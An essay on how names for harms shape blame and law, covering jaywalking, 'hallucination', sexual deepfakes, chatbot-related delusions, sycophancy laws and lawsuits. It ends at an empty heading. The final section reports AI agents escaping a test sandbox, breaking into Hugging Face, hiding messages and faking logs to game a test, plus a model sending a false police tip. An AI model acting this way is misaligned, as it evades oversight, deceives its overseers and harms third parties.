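A harm concept can be clear, popular and easy to enforce and still lead people to blame the wrong party. Early in the twentieth century, most Americans thought of city streets as public space where children could play and anybody could cross anywhere. They saw fast drivers as intruders. According to *Street Rivals* (Norton 2007), well over 210,000 Americans probably died in traffic accidents in the 1920s, and about three quarters of those killed in cities were pedestrians.

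Pedestrians called reckless motorists "joy riders". Motorists answered with "jay walkers", a "jay" being a country bumpkin who did not know how to behave in a city. The term was already an obscure Midwestern expression, and a Kansas City cartoon of 1911 used it for people who got in the way of other pedestrians. Motoring organisations redefined it to mean someone who entered the roadway where cars had the better claim.

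They had a strong motive. In 1923 some 42,000 people in Cincinnati, more than a tenth of the population, signed petitions for a law requiring devices that would shut off a car's engine at 25 miles per hour. The industry paid for a large campaign and defeated the proposal, but the scare persuaded it to change how people thought about accidents. Norton describes how it did so:

- *Ridicule.* During city safety weeks, Boy Scouts handed cards to people who crossed in the wrong place. In a New York parade, a clown let a slow-moving Model T hit him again and again.
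- *Statistics.* The car makers' association gave newspapers blank accident forms, collected the completed ones, and sent back its own conclusions about who was to blame. One of its leaders had announced that most accidents were the pedestrian's fault before the first forms came in.
- *Law.* Los Angeles brought in a traffic code in January 1925 that confined downtown pedestrians to crosswalks. The local automobile club had persuaded the city to publicise the rules before enforcing them, and policemen at first embarrassed offenders with whistles instead of arresting them.

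In five major newspapers that Norton searched, forms of the word "jaywalk" appeared in 124 articles in 1924, compared with 119 in all the years up to 1922. Bruce Cobb, a New York traffic magistrate, complained that it had become fashionable to blame jaywalking for 70 to 90 per cent of accidents, and suspected a "smoke screen". Opponents tried the term "jay driver", but it never caught on. Norton thinks it lacked powerful backers and also fit less well, because "jay" meant a bumpkin, and drivers might seem selfish or cruel but hardly unsophisticated.

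No one can say how many people died because of the word "jaywalking." Cars would have been dangerous whatever anyone called the people they hit, and a pedestrian who watched for them was safer. But the new concept made careless walking seem to be the problem, which a speed limiter would not solve. The concept also lasted in law, and California police could stop people for crossing a safe, empty street until 2023, 98 years after the Los Angeles code.

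### Names that lose their force

*Hermeneutical disarmament* (Morgan, 2024) is named for what happens when a word changes its meaning and people become less able to understand or communicate something they once used it to describe. One example is "emotional labour", which the sociologist Arlie Hochschild coined for managing one's own feelings as part of a job, as when a flight attendant has to stay friendly with an abusive passenger. Many people now use it for housework, childcare, or listening to a friend. A waiter who knows only the newer meaning may think she is exhausted because she is bad at her job, and miss the chance to press for better pay with colleagues who feel the same.

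When a word loses its old meaning, Morgan argues, other words may not fully replace it, because a long description is less useful in a short conversation, a new term takes work to spread, and someone who never learned the concept won't know there is anything to describe. Most changes of meaning do no such damage. "Meat" once meant food in general, and losing that sense did no harm because we still have the word "food".

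Some groups change a word's meaning on purpose. "Libertarian" was originally a term for left-wing opponents of private property. The free-market writer Murray Rothbard later boasted that his side had "captured a crucial word from the enemy". Similarly, a company that dislikes the concept of a new harm may find it easier to blur the concept than to refute it.

Lin Farley thought something similar had happened to "sexual harassment". The Day's *Who coined the term 'sexual harassment'?* quotes her complaint that the term had been "co-opted, sanitized, stripped of its power to shock". She told WNYC that practically every major corporation had shown its staff a training film based on her work. Corporate adoption was much of what she had wanted, but it also made the phrase a personnel department term.

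The term still covers what it covered in 1975, but listeners react to it differently, so this is not quite disarmament in Morgan's sense. The damage is also hard to see in the figures. Reported harassment among women in the federal workforce fell by more than half between the mid-1990s and 2021, while the phrase was supposedly losing its power. A dull name that every employer recognises may do more good than a shocking one that few people know. Farley's worry is more convincing for the teenagers in fast-food jobs she mentioned to WNYC, whose experiences seldom make the news.

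### "Hallucination" and other AI metaphors

In *Naming is framing*, Potter (2025) argues that people who write about AI are repeating a mistake from cybersecurity. Security experts often call users the "weakest link", which blames the employee who clicked on a malicious attachment rather than whoever built a system that one click could bring down. Potter argues that "alignment", "black box" and "hallucination" can similarly hide the people responsible by making a system seem mysterious or its problems seem purely technical.

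"Hallucination", the usual word for a chatbot's false statements, may have several of the faults described above. Its meaning has changed. According to *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026), image-processing researchers used it for output that was literally false but sometimes useful. The word also covers too much. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) points out that it groups together missing source material, unclear prompts, tampered training data, and plausible text that nobody checked. These problems have different remedies, and different people could have prevented them.

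The most serious charge against the word "hallucination" is that it shifts blame. A person who hallucinates is ill and not at fault, and the word encourages people to see a chatbot the same way. United Nations University prefers to call the problem a prediction error rooted in the system's design, which draws attention to the designer. Some experimental evidence supports the worry. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Petersen and Almor that describing an AI system as an agent or as an instrument affects how people divide responsibility between the system and its creators.

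But changing people's opinions doesn't necessarily change who has to pay for a harm. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares. The airline had in effect argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and the tribunal rejected this. "Jaywalking" was backed by a campaign, statistics and a traffic code, but nobody has shown that "hallucination" has changed the law in a comparable way.

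Better words are also harder to find than critics suggest. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* rejects the metaphor "hallucination", but its replacement, "bullshitting", also describes human behavior. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) traces the problem to a whole vocabulary borrowed from psychology, including "memory", "values" and "trust", so replacing one term would achieve little. That paper attributes failures in AI governance in significant part to this vocabulary, which is a large claim for a conceptual analysis to support.

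Brookings proposes that legislators write that an AI system "scores", "ranks" or "classifies", use "decide" only for people and institutions, and name the company that must do the testing. Because the proposal covers only laws, people could still say "hallucination", and at least learn from the word that a fluent answer may be false. Researchers are having a similar argument over the term "AI psychosis".

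### When to use a provisional name

Anyone deciding whether to act on a suspected harm can make two mistakes, missing a real harm or acting on a false one. Let *p* be the chance that the harm is real, *M* the cost of missing it, and *F* the cost of a false alarm. Holding back has an expected cost of *pM*, and acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*. Acting is better when

p > F ÷ (F + M)

The threshold depends on the consequences of naming the harm. The last ratio in this table comes from the legal maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. The other ratios are illustrations.

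| What follows from the name | Cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a missed harm | Act if the chance that the harm is real is above |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 1/20 | 5% |
| A warning label | 1/4 | 20% |
| A ban | 1 | 50% |
| Prison | 10 | 91% |

A suspicion that is 30 per cent likely to be right would therefore justify research and a warning but not a ban. On this view, the people who first took the McMartin allegations seriously were right to investigate. The error was to prosecute on evidence that belonged in the first row.

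The formula treats the decision as now or never, but people can often wait and learn more. Waiting is sensible if somebody is collecting evidence and the practice is not becoming entrenched. Waiting is a poor choice if nobody can collect evidence until the harm has a name, as with the harassment statistics that New York lacked in 1975. Scientists may also wait too long. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* criticises those who demand very strong evidence before they accept that something causes harm.

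Hansen and Tickner suggest that false alarms may do less lasting damage than missed harms because people can catch over-regulation quickly. That was true of swine flu, since it was clear within one winter that there was no epidemic, but not of jaywalking or the Kellers' conviction. A provisional name is safest when it describes what happens without assigning blame, carries no penalty yet, and has somebody in charge of revising it. The American psychiatrists' listing of internet gaming disorder for further study met these conditions fairly well.

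A bad name can be replaced quickly. In 1982 some researchers called a new disease "gay-related immune deficiency". Cases among injecting drug users and people with haemophilia showed that the name was wrong, and by September the US Centers for Disease Control was using "AIDS". But the public went on thinking of AIDS as a gay disease for years.

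## Sexual deepfakes and harmful chatbot relationships: AI harms recognised within a few years

The word "deepfake" came from one of the people doing the harm. In the autumn of 2017, an anonymous user of the discussion site Reddit, who called himself "deepfakes", began posting pornographic videos in which software had replaced the performers' faces with those of famous actresses. The journalist Samantha Cole reported on them in December. Other users copied his method and called the resulting videos deepfakes. Their forum had about 90,000 members when Reddit closed it in February 2018. The name caught on at once, but it describes a technique and leaves out the woman in the video and whether she agreed. Some legal scholars prefer "image-based sexual abuse", which also covers real pictures.

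### Sexual deepfakes and the law on intimate images

The first systematic counts appeared in 2019. Deeptrace, an Amsterdam security company, found 14,678 deepfake videos online that autumn, nearly twice as many as seven months earlier, and 96 per cent of them were pornographic. On the deepfake pornography sites it examined, everyone depicted was a woman. The company could count only publicly available videos, so it missed any that pupils shared privately by phone, and it did not count victims. Rebecca Umbach and colleagues later surveyed more than 16,000 people in ten countries, and 2.2 per cent said that somebody had made a sexual deepfake of them, a figure that leaves out people who never found out.

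Virginia acted before Deeptrace published its autumn count. Since 2014 it had been a crime there to spread a nude picture of another person without permission in order to coerce, harass or intimidate them. An amendment that took effect in July 2019 extended the law to protect people whose pictures had been used to make a fake nude. In October, less than two years after the first videos appeared, California gave victims of sexual deepfakes a right to sue.

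This speed was largely due to earlier work on real photographs. From about 2012, American women whose former partners had posted nude pictures of them campaigned against what newspapers called "revenge porn", and by 2019 more than forty states had laws on non-consensual intimate images. Virginia's legislators therefore only had to add a few words to an existing offence, and they already accepted that publishing a sexual picture of someone without consent could do serious harm.

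The older concept did not fit perfectly. A deepfake is false, so it does not reveal something private as a leaked photograph does. Defamation law deals with falsehoods, but a website can label its videos as fakes and so deceive nobody, even though the label does little to help the woman shown. Virginia's law requires an intent to coerce, harass or intimidate, so it may also exclude someone who makes the videos for money or for fun.

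Congress dealt with part of this mismatch in the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025 after the House passed it by 409 votes to 2. The act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, punishable by up to two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. For a real photograph of an adult, prosecutors must show that the person could reasonably have expected privacy. They do not have to show this for what the act calls a "digital forgery", since there was no private moment to protect. However, the forgery must be realistic enough that a reasonable person would take it for a real picture. The act also gave platforms a year to set up a system for removing reported images within 48 hours. Digital rights groups objected that the act had few safeguards against false reports, so people might use it to remove lawful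 material.

Meanwhile, states kept tightening their own laws. KESQ's *Governor Newsom signs bills on AI, child safety, and antisemitism* reports that in October 2025 California raised its penalties for distributing deepfake pornography.

### Grok, January 2026

At the end of December 2025, users of the social network X found that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, would edit photographs that other people had posted. Many asked it to put women into bikinis or transparent clothing, and the results appeared publicly under the women's own posts. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a random sample of 20,000 images that about 3 million of the 4.6 million images Grok made in eleven days were sexualised, and that some 23,000 of those showed children. The *New York Times* counted only sexualised images of women, over nine days, and estimated 1.8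 million.

Neither figure is a count of crimes. The campaign group did not establish which of the people depicted had consented, and much of what it counted probably fell outside the Take It Down Act, which covers nudity and sexual acts but not bikinis. The platforms' duty to remove images had not yet taken effect. The United States had a well-known name for the harm, a federal crime and dozens of state laws, but still no rule that clearly stopped a company from offering the service.

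X restricted the feature in mid-January, after Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok and officials in Britain and California had opened investigations. In February a British law took effect that made it a crime to create such an image of an adult or to ask someone else to create one. Previously, only sharing these images had been a crime. The American requirement to remove such images took effect on 19 May. When the European Union postponed its rules for high-risk AI, it added a ban on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent.

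Sexual deepfakes spread even though the term and the first laws against them came early. In 2023 one company counted 95,820 deepfake videos online, over six times Deeptrace's figure, though the two companies' methods differed. Most of the early laws punished individuals after they had published something, and many of those individuals were anonymous or were schoolboys. The tools also became much easier to use. In 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of sixteen "undressing" sites that had received 200 million visits in six months. Sexual deepfakes might have spread even faster without the laws, but nobody has a good comparison to test this. The newer rules target the companies that supply the tools, which seems more promising because there are far fewer suppliers than users.

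### Delusions and chatbots

It is much harder to tell whether a chatbot has made someone's illness worse than to see what is wrong with a deepfake. In August 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested in an editorial that chatbots might produce delusions (false beliefs held despite clear evidence against them) in people prone to psychosis, a loss of contact with reality. He had no cases to report. According to the literature review *The Parallel Consultation*, he reasoned that the conversations seem realistic while the technology behind them is hard to understand, which leaves room for paranoia.

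Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots* describes the cases he then heard about in numerous messages from chatbot users and especially from their relatives. This makes sense, since a person with a delusion does not recognise it as one. By the summer of 2025 newspapers were reporting such cases regularly. Hudon and Stip (2025), in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”*, discuss two from Canada. A man of 26 developed delusions about living in a simulation after months of intensive exchanges with ChatGPT, and was hospitalised. A man of 47 became convinced that he had discovered a revolutionary mathematical theory because the chatbot kept telling him so.

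News reports can't show how often something happens, so Østergaard's group searched the records of nearly 54,000 patients of a regional psychiatric service in Denmark. According to Petrova (2026), in *AI and mental health*, the researchers searched more than ten million notes, written between September 2022 and June 2025, for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty misspellings they had got from ChatGPT. They found 181 notes on 126 patients. Two researchers read these and judged that chatbot use had possibly harmed 38 patients. The most common problems were delusions (eleven cases), suicidal thoughts or self-harm (six) and eating disorders (five). Another 32 patients had used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, for example to understand their symptoms or to feel less lonely.

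Østergaard told Aarhus University that the study had found only "the tip of the iceberg". That is plausible, because nobody had routinely asked the patients about chatbots. But some of the 38 might have become just as ill without using a chatbot, so the study may have overcounted some cases as well as missed others.

### The Vanderbilt study

In October 2026 a larger study appeared from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, started from the records of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care between December 2022 and April 2026. They searched for words related to AI, kept only patients with a diagnosis of a psychotic disorder, and read the notes to discard accidental matches. This left 73 people, whom they divided into three groups:

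- 17 had used AI in a neutral way, such as asking ChatGPT for recipes.
- 28 had delusions involving AI, but their notes did not mention that they had used a chatbot.
- 28 had used a chatbot in a way that made their psychosis worse, which is what the study means by "AI psychosis".

The researchers then sorted the last 28 by what the chatbot had done:

| Category | What it means | Patients |
|---|---|---|
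| Amplifier | The chatbot worsened existing symptoms by validating distorted ideas | 18 |
| Object | The AI became the subject of the delusion | 6 |
| Catalyst | The chatbot brought on new symptoms in someone previously healthy | 3 |
| Co-author | Patient and chatbot developed a harmful story together over many exchanges | 0 |
| None of these | | 1 |

Seventeen of the 28 were in their first episode of psychosis, a much larger share than in the other two groups. This is compatible with there being only three catalysts, because a first episode can build up for some time before anyone treats it, and 25 of the 28 had taken psychiatric medication at some point. A chatbot can offer answers at any time, and Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News (*AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode*, 2026) that people in this early phase are "hungry for answers" about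 what they are starting to experience.

The study probably found no co-authors because it relied on doctors' notes. A note might record that a patient had been talking to ChatGPT about secret messages, but it would seldom record who had suggested what. Only the chat logs could show that, and Bergson and colleagues ask for future studies to use them. The two raters agreed on the categories in 83 per cent of cases, which is decent, but nobody has tested the categories clinically. The researchers chose their own hospital after clinicians there had noticed more patients with AI-related delusions, so it may not be typical.

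Twenty-four of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for flattery, in May 2024, but Bergson and colleagues say that their design cannot establish causation. The study covered about 17 months before the release and 23 months after it, so about 16 of the 28 cases would have fallen in the later period if they had arrived at a constant rate. Over the same years, more people were also using chatbots and more doctors were asking about them.

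### Three percentages that do not measure the same thing

The Vanderbilt study put the prevalence of AI psychosis at 0.013 per cent, or 28 of 215,712 patients. These patients included everyone who received mental health care, whether for mild anxiety or schizophrenia, but only those with a psychotic disorder could be counted as cases. If, for illustration, one in twenty of all the patients had such a disorder, the rate among them would be about 0.26 per cent. The Danish study found delusions in eleven of about 54,000 patients, or 0.02 per cent, and possible harm of any kind in 0.07 per cent.

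OpenAI has also published a figure of 0.07 per cent, but this is a coincidence. In October 2025 the company estimated that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so this would be over 560,000 people a week. Bergson and colleagues say their own estimate "converges" with OpenAI's, but it is hard to see how. OpenAI's figure is five times as large, covers one week instead of forty months, and concerns users in general instead of patients. It also counts signs of illness in conversations, whatever caused them, and any group of 800 million people will include many who are psychotic for reasons unrelated to chatbots.

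False alarms can also distort the estimate, as with any rare harm. Software that wrongly flagged seven users in every 10,000 would produce OpenAI's whole figure even if it found no real cases. The estimate is a reason to investigate, but neither it nor the hospital studies measure how many people chatbots have harmed.

### "AI psychosis" and its rivals

The term "AI psychosis" spread through the press in 2025, and psychiatrists still have not agreed on what it covers. Hudon and Stip say they use it strictly as a descriptive label, not to propose a new diagnosis. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, apply it both to psychosis induced by AI and to psychosis merely associated with it. *The Parallel Consultation* uses "AI-associated psychosis".

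Tong, Gong and Yao (2026), in *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, prefer the term "AI-induced psychosis" because they think it is more precise about the cause. But they also say they do not mean "induced" causally, which undermines their reason for preferring it. Readers will take the word to mean "caused", yet the Vanderbilt researchers found only three patients in whom a chatbot seemed to have set off new symptoms.

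Tong and colleagues are more helpful on what the label may be mixing together. They distinguish four possibilities:

1. An ordinary psychotic illness in which AI happens to supply the theme, as radio and satellites did for earlier patients.
2. Psychosis that stress involving AI has brought on in a vulnerable person.
3. An exaggerated belief that a flattering chatbot has strengthened, in someone who is not psychotic.
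4. A mood disorder, such as mania, with delusions about AI.

The choice affects who counts. The Canadian with the mathematical theory could belong to the third group, but the Vanderbilt study would have excluded him unless a doctor had diagnosed a psychotic disorder. The case report *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient whose doctors regarded the chatbot as one of several factors and not the primary cause. Some people would call that AI psychosis and others drug-induced psychosis.

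"Psychosis" may be the wrong word, because most of the reported cases involve delusions, and Tong and colleagues note that the sensory hallucinations typical of schizophrenia are uncommon. The word also draws attention away from other harms. In the Danish study, 27 of the 38 patients were in categories other than delusions, so an official looking only for AI psychosis would probably have missed most of them. The term "chatbot-related delusions" describes what has happened without implying who or what caused it.

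### Sycophancy, from research papers to statute

One suspected cause of the delusions has a less disputed name, "sycophancy", which AI researchers use for a chatbot's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic found that larger language models were more likely to repeat a user's political views back to them. The next year Mrinank Sharma and colleagues tested five AI assistants and found that the assistants sometimes gave up a correct answer when the user doubted it, and praised an argument more when the user said they liked it.

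Part of the explanation is how companies train these systems:

1. People compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer.
2. A second model learns to predict these preferences.
3. The chatbot learns to give answers that the second model scores highly.

People sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one, so chatbots learn to agree. This is annoying when somebody wants comments on a business plan and may be dangerous when somebody believes the neighbours are spying on them.

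In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, whose retirement some users later mourned, because the update had made the model excessively flattering. The company used the researchers' word, "sycophancy", in its explanation. By December law enforcement was using it too. *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (Pennsylvania Attorney General, 2025) announced a letter to the main AI companies, in which the Attorneys General (2025) defined sycophancy as what happens when an AI model "single-mindedly pursues human approval". They demanded safety tests, warnings, public records of incidents and, if nothing else worked, product recalls. They also classed sycophantic outputs as dark patterns, which put them within reach of existing consumer protection law.

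The letter defines its other main term, "delusional outputs", less carefully. A footnote defines these as outputs that are false or likely to mislead, including those that make a chatbot seem human. By this definition, a chatbot that gives the wrong time for a train has produced a delusional output. This extends a psychiatric term to ordinary mistakes, a form of concept creep that usually takes years. A chatbot can also reinforce a real delusion without stating anything false, just by asking interested questions about it.

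### Companion chatbot laws

By September 2026 twelve states had passed laws on "companion chatbots", meaning roughly those that carry on a continuing, human-like conversation with a user. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) compare these laws in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. According to the comparison, all twelve require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI system, and to have a procedure for noticing when a user mentions suicide or self-harm and referring that person to help.

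The laws otherwise differ. Ten of them give minors extra protection, for example against sexual content or attempts to make them emotionally dependent. Most require "reasonable measures", but Connecticut forbids companies from offering minors a chatbot if they could foresee that it is *capable* of certain harmful interactions. Several states also prohibit chatbots from posing as licensed therapists. Oregon requires companies to draw on clinical expertise when deciding how to respond to a user who keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving a helpline number.

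These laws arrived quickly, but campaigners were not always satisfied with them. California passed its first chatbot law in October 2025, as part of a children's safety package announced by the Governor of California (2025). James Steyer of the children's group Common Sense Media called the law "basically a Nothing Burger" and said the technology industry had got it weakened, according to The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids*. California went further in September 2026. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, reports that companies there must now assess the risks their chatbots pose to children, show how they have tried to remove those risks, and submit to an independent audit. Another measure put a four-year moratorium on chatbot toys for children under 16, according to DanvilleSanRamon.

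New York already had a companion chatbot law, and in October 2026 it added a much stricter one for minors. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reports that the bill passed the state Assembly unanimously, despite significant opposition from technology and business groups. From 1 January 2027, the law bans twelve "unsafe AI companion features" for users under 18, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. Steyer called it the strongest such law in the country, though his group helped write it, according to the New York State Senate.

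Some of the twelve features are easy to condemn, such as encouraging suicide, producing sexual content, or telling a child to keep conversations secret. Others are much broader. The middle column below paraphrases the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), and the right-hand column gives imaginary cases that the wording might cover:

| Feature | What the law forbids | A harmless case it might cover |
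|---|---|---|
| Human character | Suggesting that the chatbot is a real or fictional human | Playing Macbeth for a pupil who is learning lines |
| Authority | Implying a professional relationship or position of authority | Acting as a maths tutor |
| Opinions | Giving answers framed as personal opinions | Saying which of two poems it prefers |
| Flattery | "Flattery or sycophancy" | Telling a pupil that an essay is good |
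| Memory | Using health or personal information more than twelve hours old | Remembering a nut allergy when suggesting a recipe |

The law exempts chatbots that can only do customer service, research or technical help, but not general chatbots such as ChatGPT. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, that several categories are broad and somewhat undefined, so it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". This is true of flattery, but the memory rule is precise. Its problem is that it would stop a chatbot from asking a bullied child the next day how things were going.

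Researchers could help define sycophancy. Sharma's team showed assistants the same text several times and changed only what the user claimed to think of it. An assistant is sycophantic if its verdict follows the user's opinion, but not if it praises an essay because the essay is good. However, this test measures a tendency over many answers, while New York's law forbids a feature that produces flattery "at any point" in a conversation. The state attorney general can write detailed rules and could adopt such a test in them. Without one, cautious companies may exclude teenagers, and the others will have to guess what counts as flattery.

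### The lawsuits

Families went to court before most of these laws existed. In October 2024, after her 14-year-old son's suicide, Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, whose chatbots imitate fictional characters. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of her claims and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Both companies agreed to settle in January 2026, before a verdict. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him to kill himself. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death.

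In June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and in September British Columbia sued over a school shooting. On 14 October eight more states, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia, filed separate suits in their own courts. Associated Press' *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI, saying its hurting kids* (2026) reports Iowa's allegations that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people towards suicide. OpenAI replied that it had built in protections for children and would keep improving them. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) adds that dozens of private suits are under way and that 42 states are investigating the company.

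The eight states are suing OpenAI under consumer protection laws and have mostly avoided the question of what chatbots do to people's minds. These laws bar a company from selling a dangerous product and misleading the public about it, so the cases may depend on whether OpenAI told the truth about ChatGPT's safety. The same approach worked against Meta, which agreed in August 2026 to a settlement worth up to $18 billion over claims that it had designed its products to addict children. The suits against OpenAI were less than two months old in early December, so it is too soon to say how courts will treat them.

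OpenAI will probably argue that ChatGPT's answers are protected speech, and that the people harmed were in crisis long before they used it. The Vanderbilt figures seem to give the second argument some support, since chatbots had mostly worsened symptoms that patients already had, but that support is limited. American injury law generally requires defendants to take victims as they are, so worsening an illness can count as an injury even if the patient was unusually vulnerable. The plaintiff would still have to prove that the chatbot worsened the illness, and a jury would want to see the full record of the conversations. Families often have such records, whereas most asbestos workers had no comparable record of their exposure to the dust.

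### Did the law run ahead of the evidence?

The harms have reached different stages:

| | Sexual deepfakes | Chatbot-related delusions | Companion chatbots' harm to minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Widely known | Disputed | None; the laws list behaviours |
| Criteria | Mostly agreed, except for images that stop short of nudity | Not agreed | Differ from state to state |
| Measure | Counts of images, a few surveys of victims | Two studies of medical records, no reliable rate | No reliable rate |
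| Law | Federal crime, many state and foreign laws | No specific law; general consumer law is being tried in court | Twelve states by September 2026 |

The first laws against sexual deepfakes came slightly before counts of the videos. This did not matter much, because each video clearly wronged the woman in it, however many there were. The more serious fault was that the early laws mainly targeted users.

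The chatbot laws are harder to judge. New York enacted its first companion chatbot law in May 2025. On 7 October, a review in Psychiatric Times (2025) reported no known systematic monitoring or research on chatbot harms, and California's governor signed that state's first law six days later. Østergaard's group released the Danish figures only in November. Even later, *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* included 119 articles, but those on AI psychosis mainly proposed ways chatbots might reinforce delusions.

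So legislators acted before anyone had measured the problem, mainly in response to the suicides of particular teenagers. Their first measures were to tell people that they are talking to a machine and to give suicidal users a helpline number. These do little damage if the danger turns out to be smaller than it looked, so a modest probability of real harm is enough to justify them. New York's second law could do more damage if it is mistaken, because teenagers could lose features that some of them find useful. The bans on encouraging suicide or secrecy need no further research, since an adult who said such things to a child would also be doing wrong. The bans on opinions, on questions about feelings and on memory rest on a guess that a more distant chatbot is safer. That may be right, but the hospital studies did not test it.

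The law also lags behind the evidence in another way. The median age of the Vanderbilt patients with AI psychosis was 27.5, and the youngest was 17, so New York's new ban would protect hardly any people like them. In all twelve states, the duties that cover adults concern disclosure, suicide and self-harm, but someone who thinks a chatbot has helped him discover the secret of the universe may show no sign of wanting to hurt himself.

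Some of the laws should produce evidence. From July 2027 California will require companies to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, and New York's attorney general has to run a website for complaints about chatbots used by minors. Both will provide counts, but calculating rates would also require the companies to disclose how many people were using the chatbots and for how long.

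## AI harms that still lack settled concepts

The families who sued over chatbots could identify an injured person and a company that had supplied the product. Both are harder to identify when an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little human direction, does damage nobody asked for. They are harder still to identify when doctors slowly get worse at their jobs or people in general lose influence over the institutions they live under.

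### Two incidents in July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had turned off the filters that normally block such work and was running the models in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no internet access. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) recounts that agents built on two of the models, one of them unreleased, escaped the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. KQED notes that OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to break into another company's servers. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack with its own test.

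About 700 agents took part in the attack over about two and a half days, according to the legal complaint described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). They reached five customer datasets. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, adds that the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Hugging Face thought the attack was meant to get the test answers. METR, a non-profit that OpenAI allowed to investigate, concluded in August that the agents had mainly sought information on how the test was scored.

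In the same month, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model made by Anthropic, submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic disclosed this in October, in a report on unintended actions by its models during evaluations and internal use. The tip had been marked as spam, and Anthropic called the impact of all the actions in the report minimal. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

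Either of these acts would have been easy to name if a person had done it, but so far the names vary. OpenAI announced the break-in as an "unprecedented cyber incident", while California's attorney general calls it a cyberattack. Researchers speak of "loss of control" or of "misalignment", which means that a system pursues something other than what its developers intended and is unrelated to conceptual misalignment. Journalists write about "rogue" agents. The choice of term affects who seems to be at fault. Calling the system a rogue agent makes it sound like a bad employee of a decent firm, while calling the event a failure of containment clearly blames whoever was responsible for building the containment.

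### Crime, product defect, negligence or accident

Lawyers have several old categories that partly fit these events, each with different consequences:

| Category | What it usually requires | Break-in at Hugging Face | False police tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | A person with a guilty mind | No human is known to have ordered the attack | No human is known to have meant to mislead the police |
| Product defect | A supplier, a defective product and an injury | The model chiefly responsible was never released | The model was on sale, but its maker was running it |
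| Negligence | A lack of reasonable care that causes damage | Fits well, if the danger was foreseeable | Fits, but there was hardly any damage |
| Accident | Nobody failed to take reasonable care | Depends on the warning signs | Depends on the warning signs |

Criminal law is the worst fit for harm done by unsupervised AI, because prosecutors need someone who intended the act or recklessly ignored the danger, and a court can't try software. California's 2025 AI safety law, SB 53, deals with this by using a comparison. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes conduct by an unsupervised model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human". This wording lets the law cover such conduct without a human perpetrator, but it doesn't make anyone guilty of a crime.

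Product law is also an awkward fit, because it developed around things that people buy. A European directive is due to treat software, including AI, as a product from 9 December 2026, but it applies to products that a company has put on the market. A group of American attorneys general still used the language of products when they wrote to OpenAI about the break-in. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, OpenAI had "released" an experimental model without adequate safeguards. Florida's suit over ChatGPT fits product law better, since ChatGPT is on sale to the public. The suit's grounds include strict liability, which doesn't depend on proof of carelessness, as well as negligence, misrepresentation and public nuisance (PPC Land, 2026).

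That leaves negligence and accident, and the choice between them depends on what OpenAI could have foreseen. Negligence is the more natural description, even though "unprecedented" suggests an accident. METR had reported a few months earlier that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests, and Mission Local reports that OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. The standard of care is still unsettled, because no court has decided how secure a sandbox has to be.

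Harm by AI agents mostly falls under several existing legal concepts at once. A smaller gap remains within that overlap, in cases that lack the guilty person the law would normally identify.

### California's lawsuit

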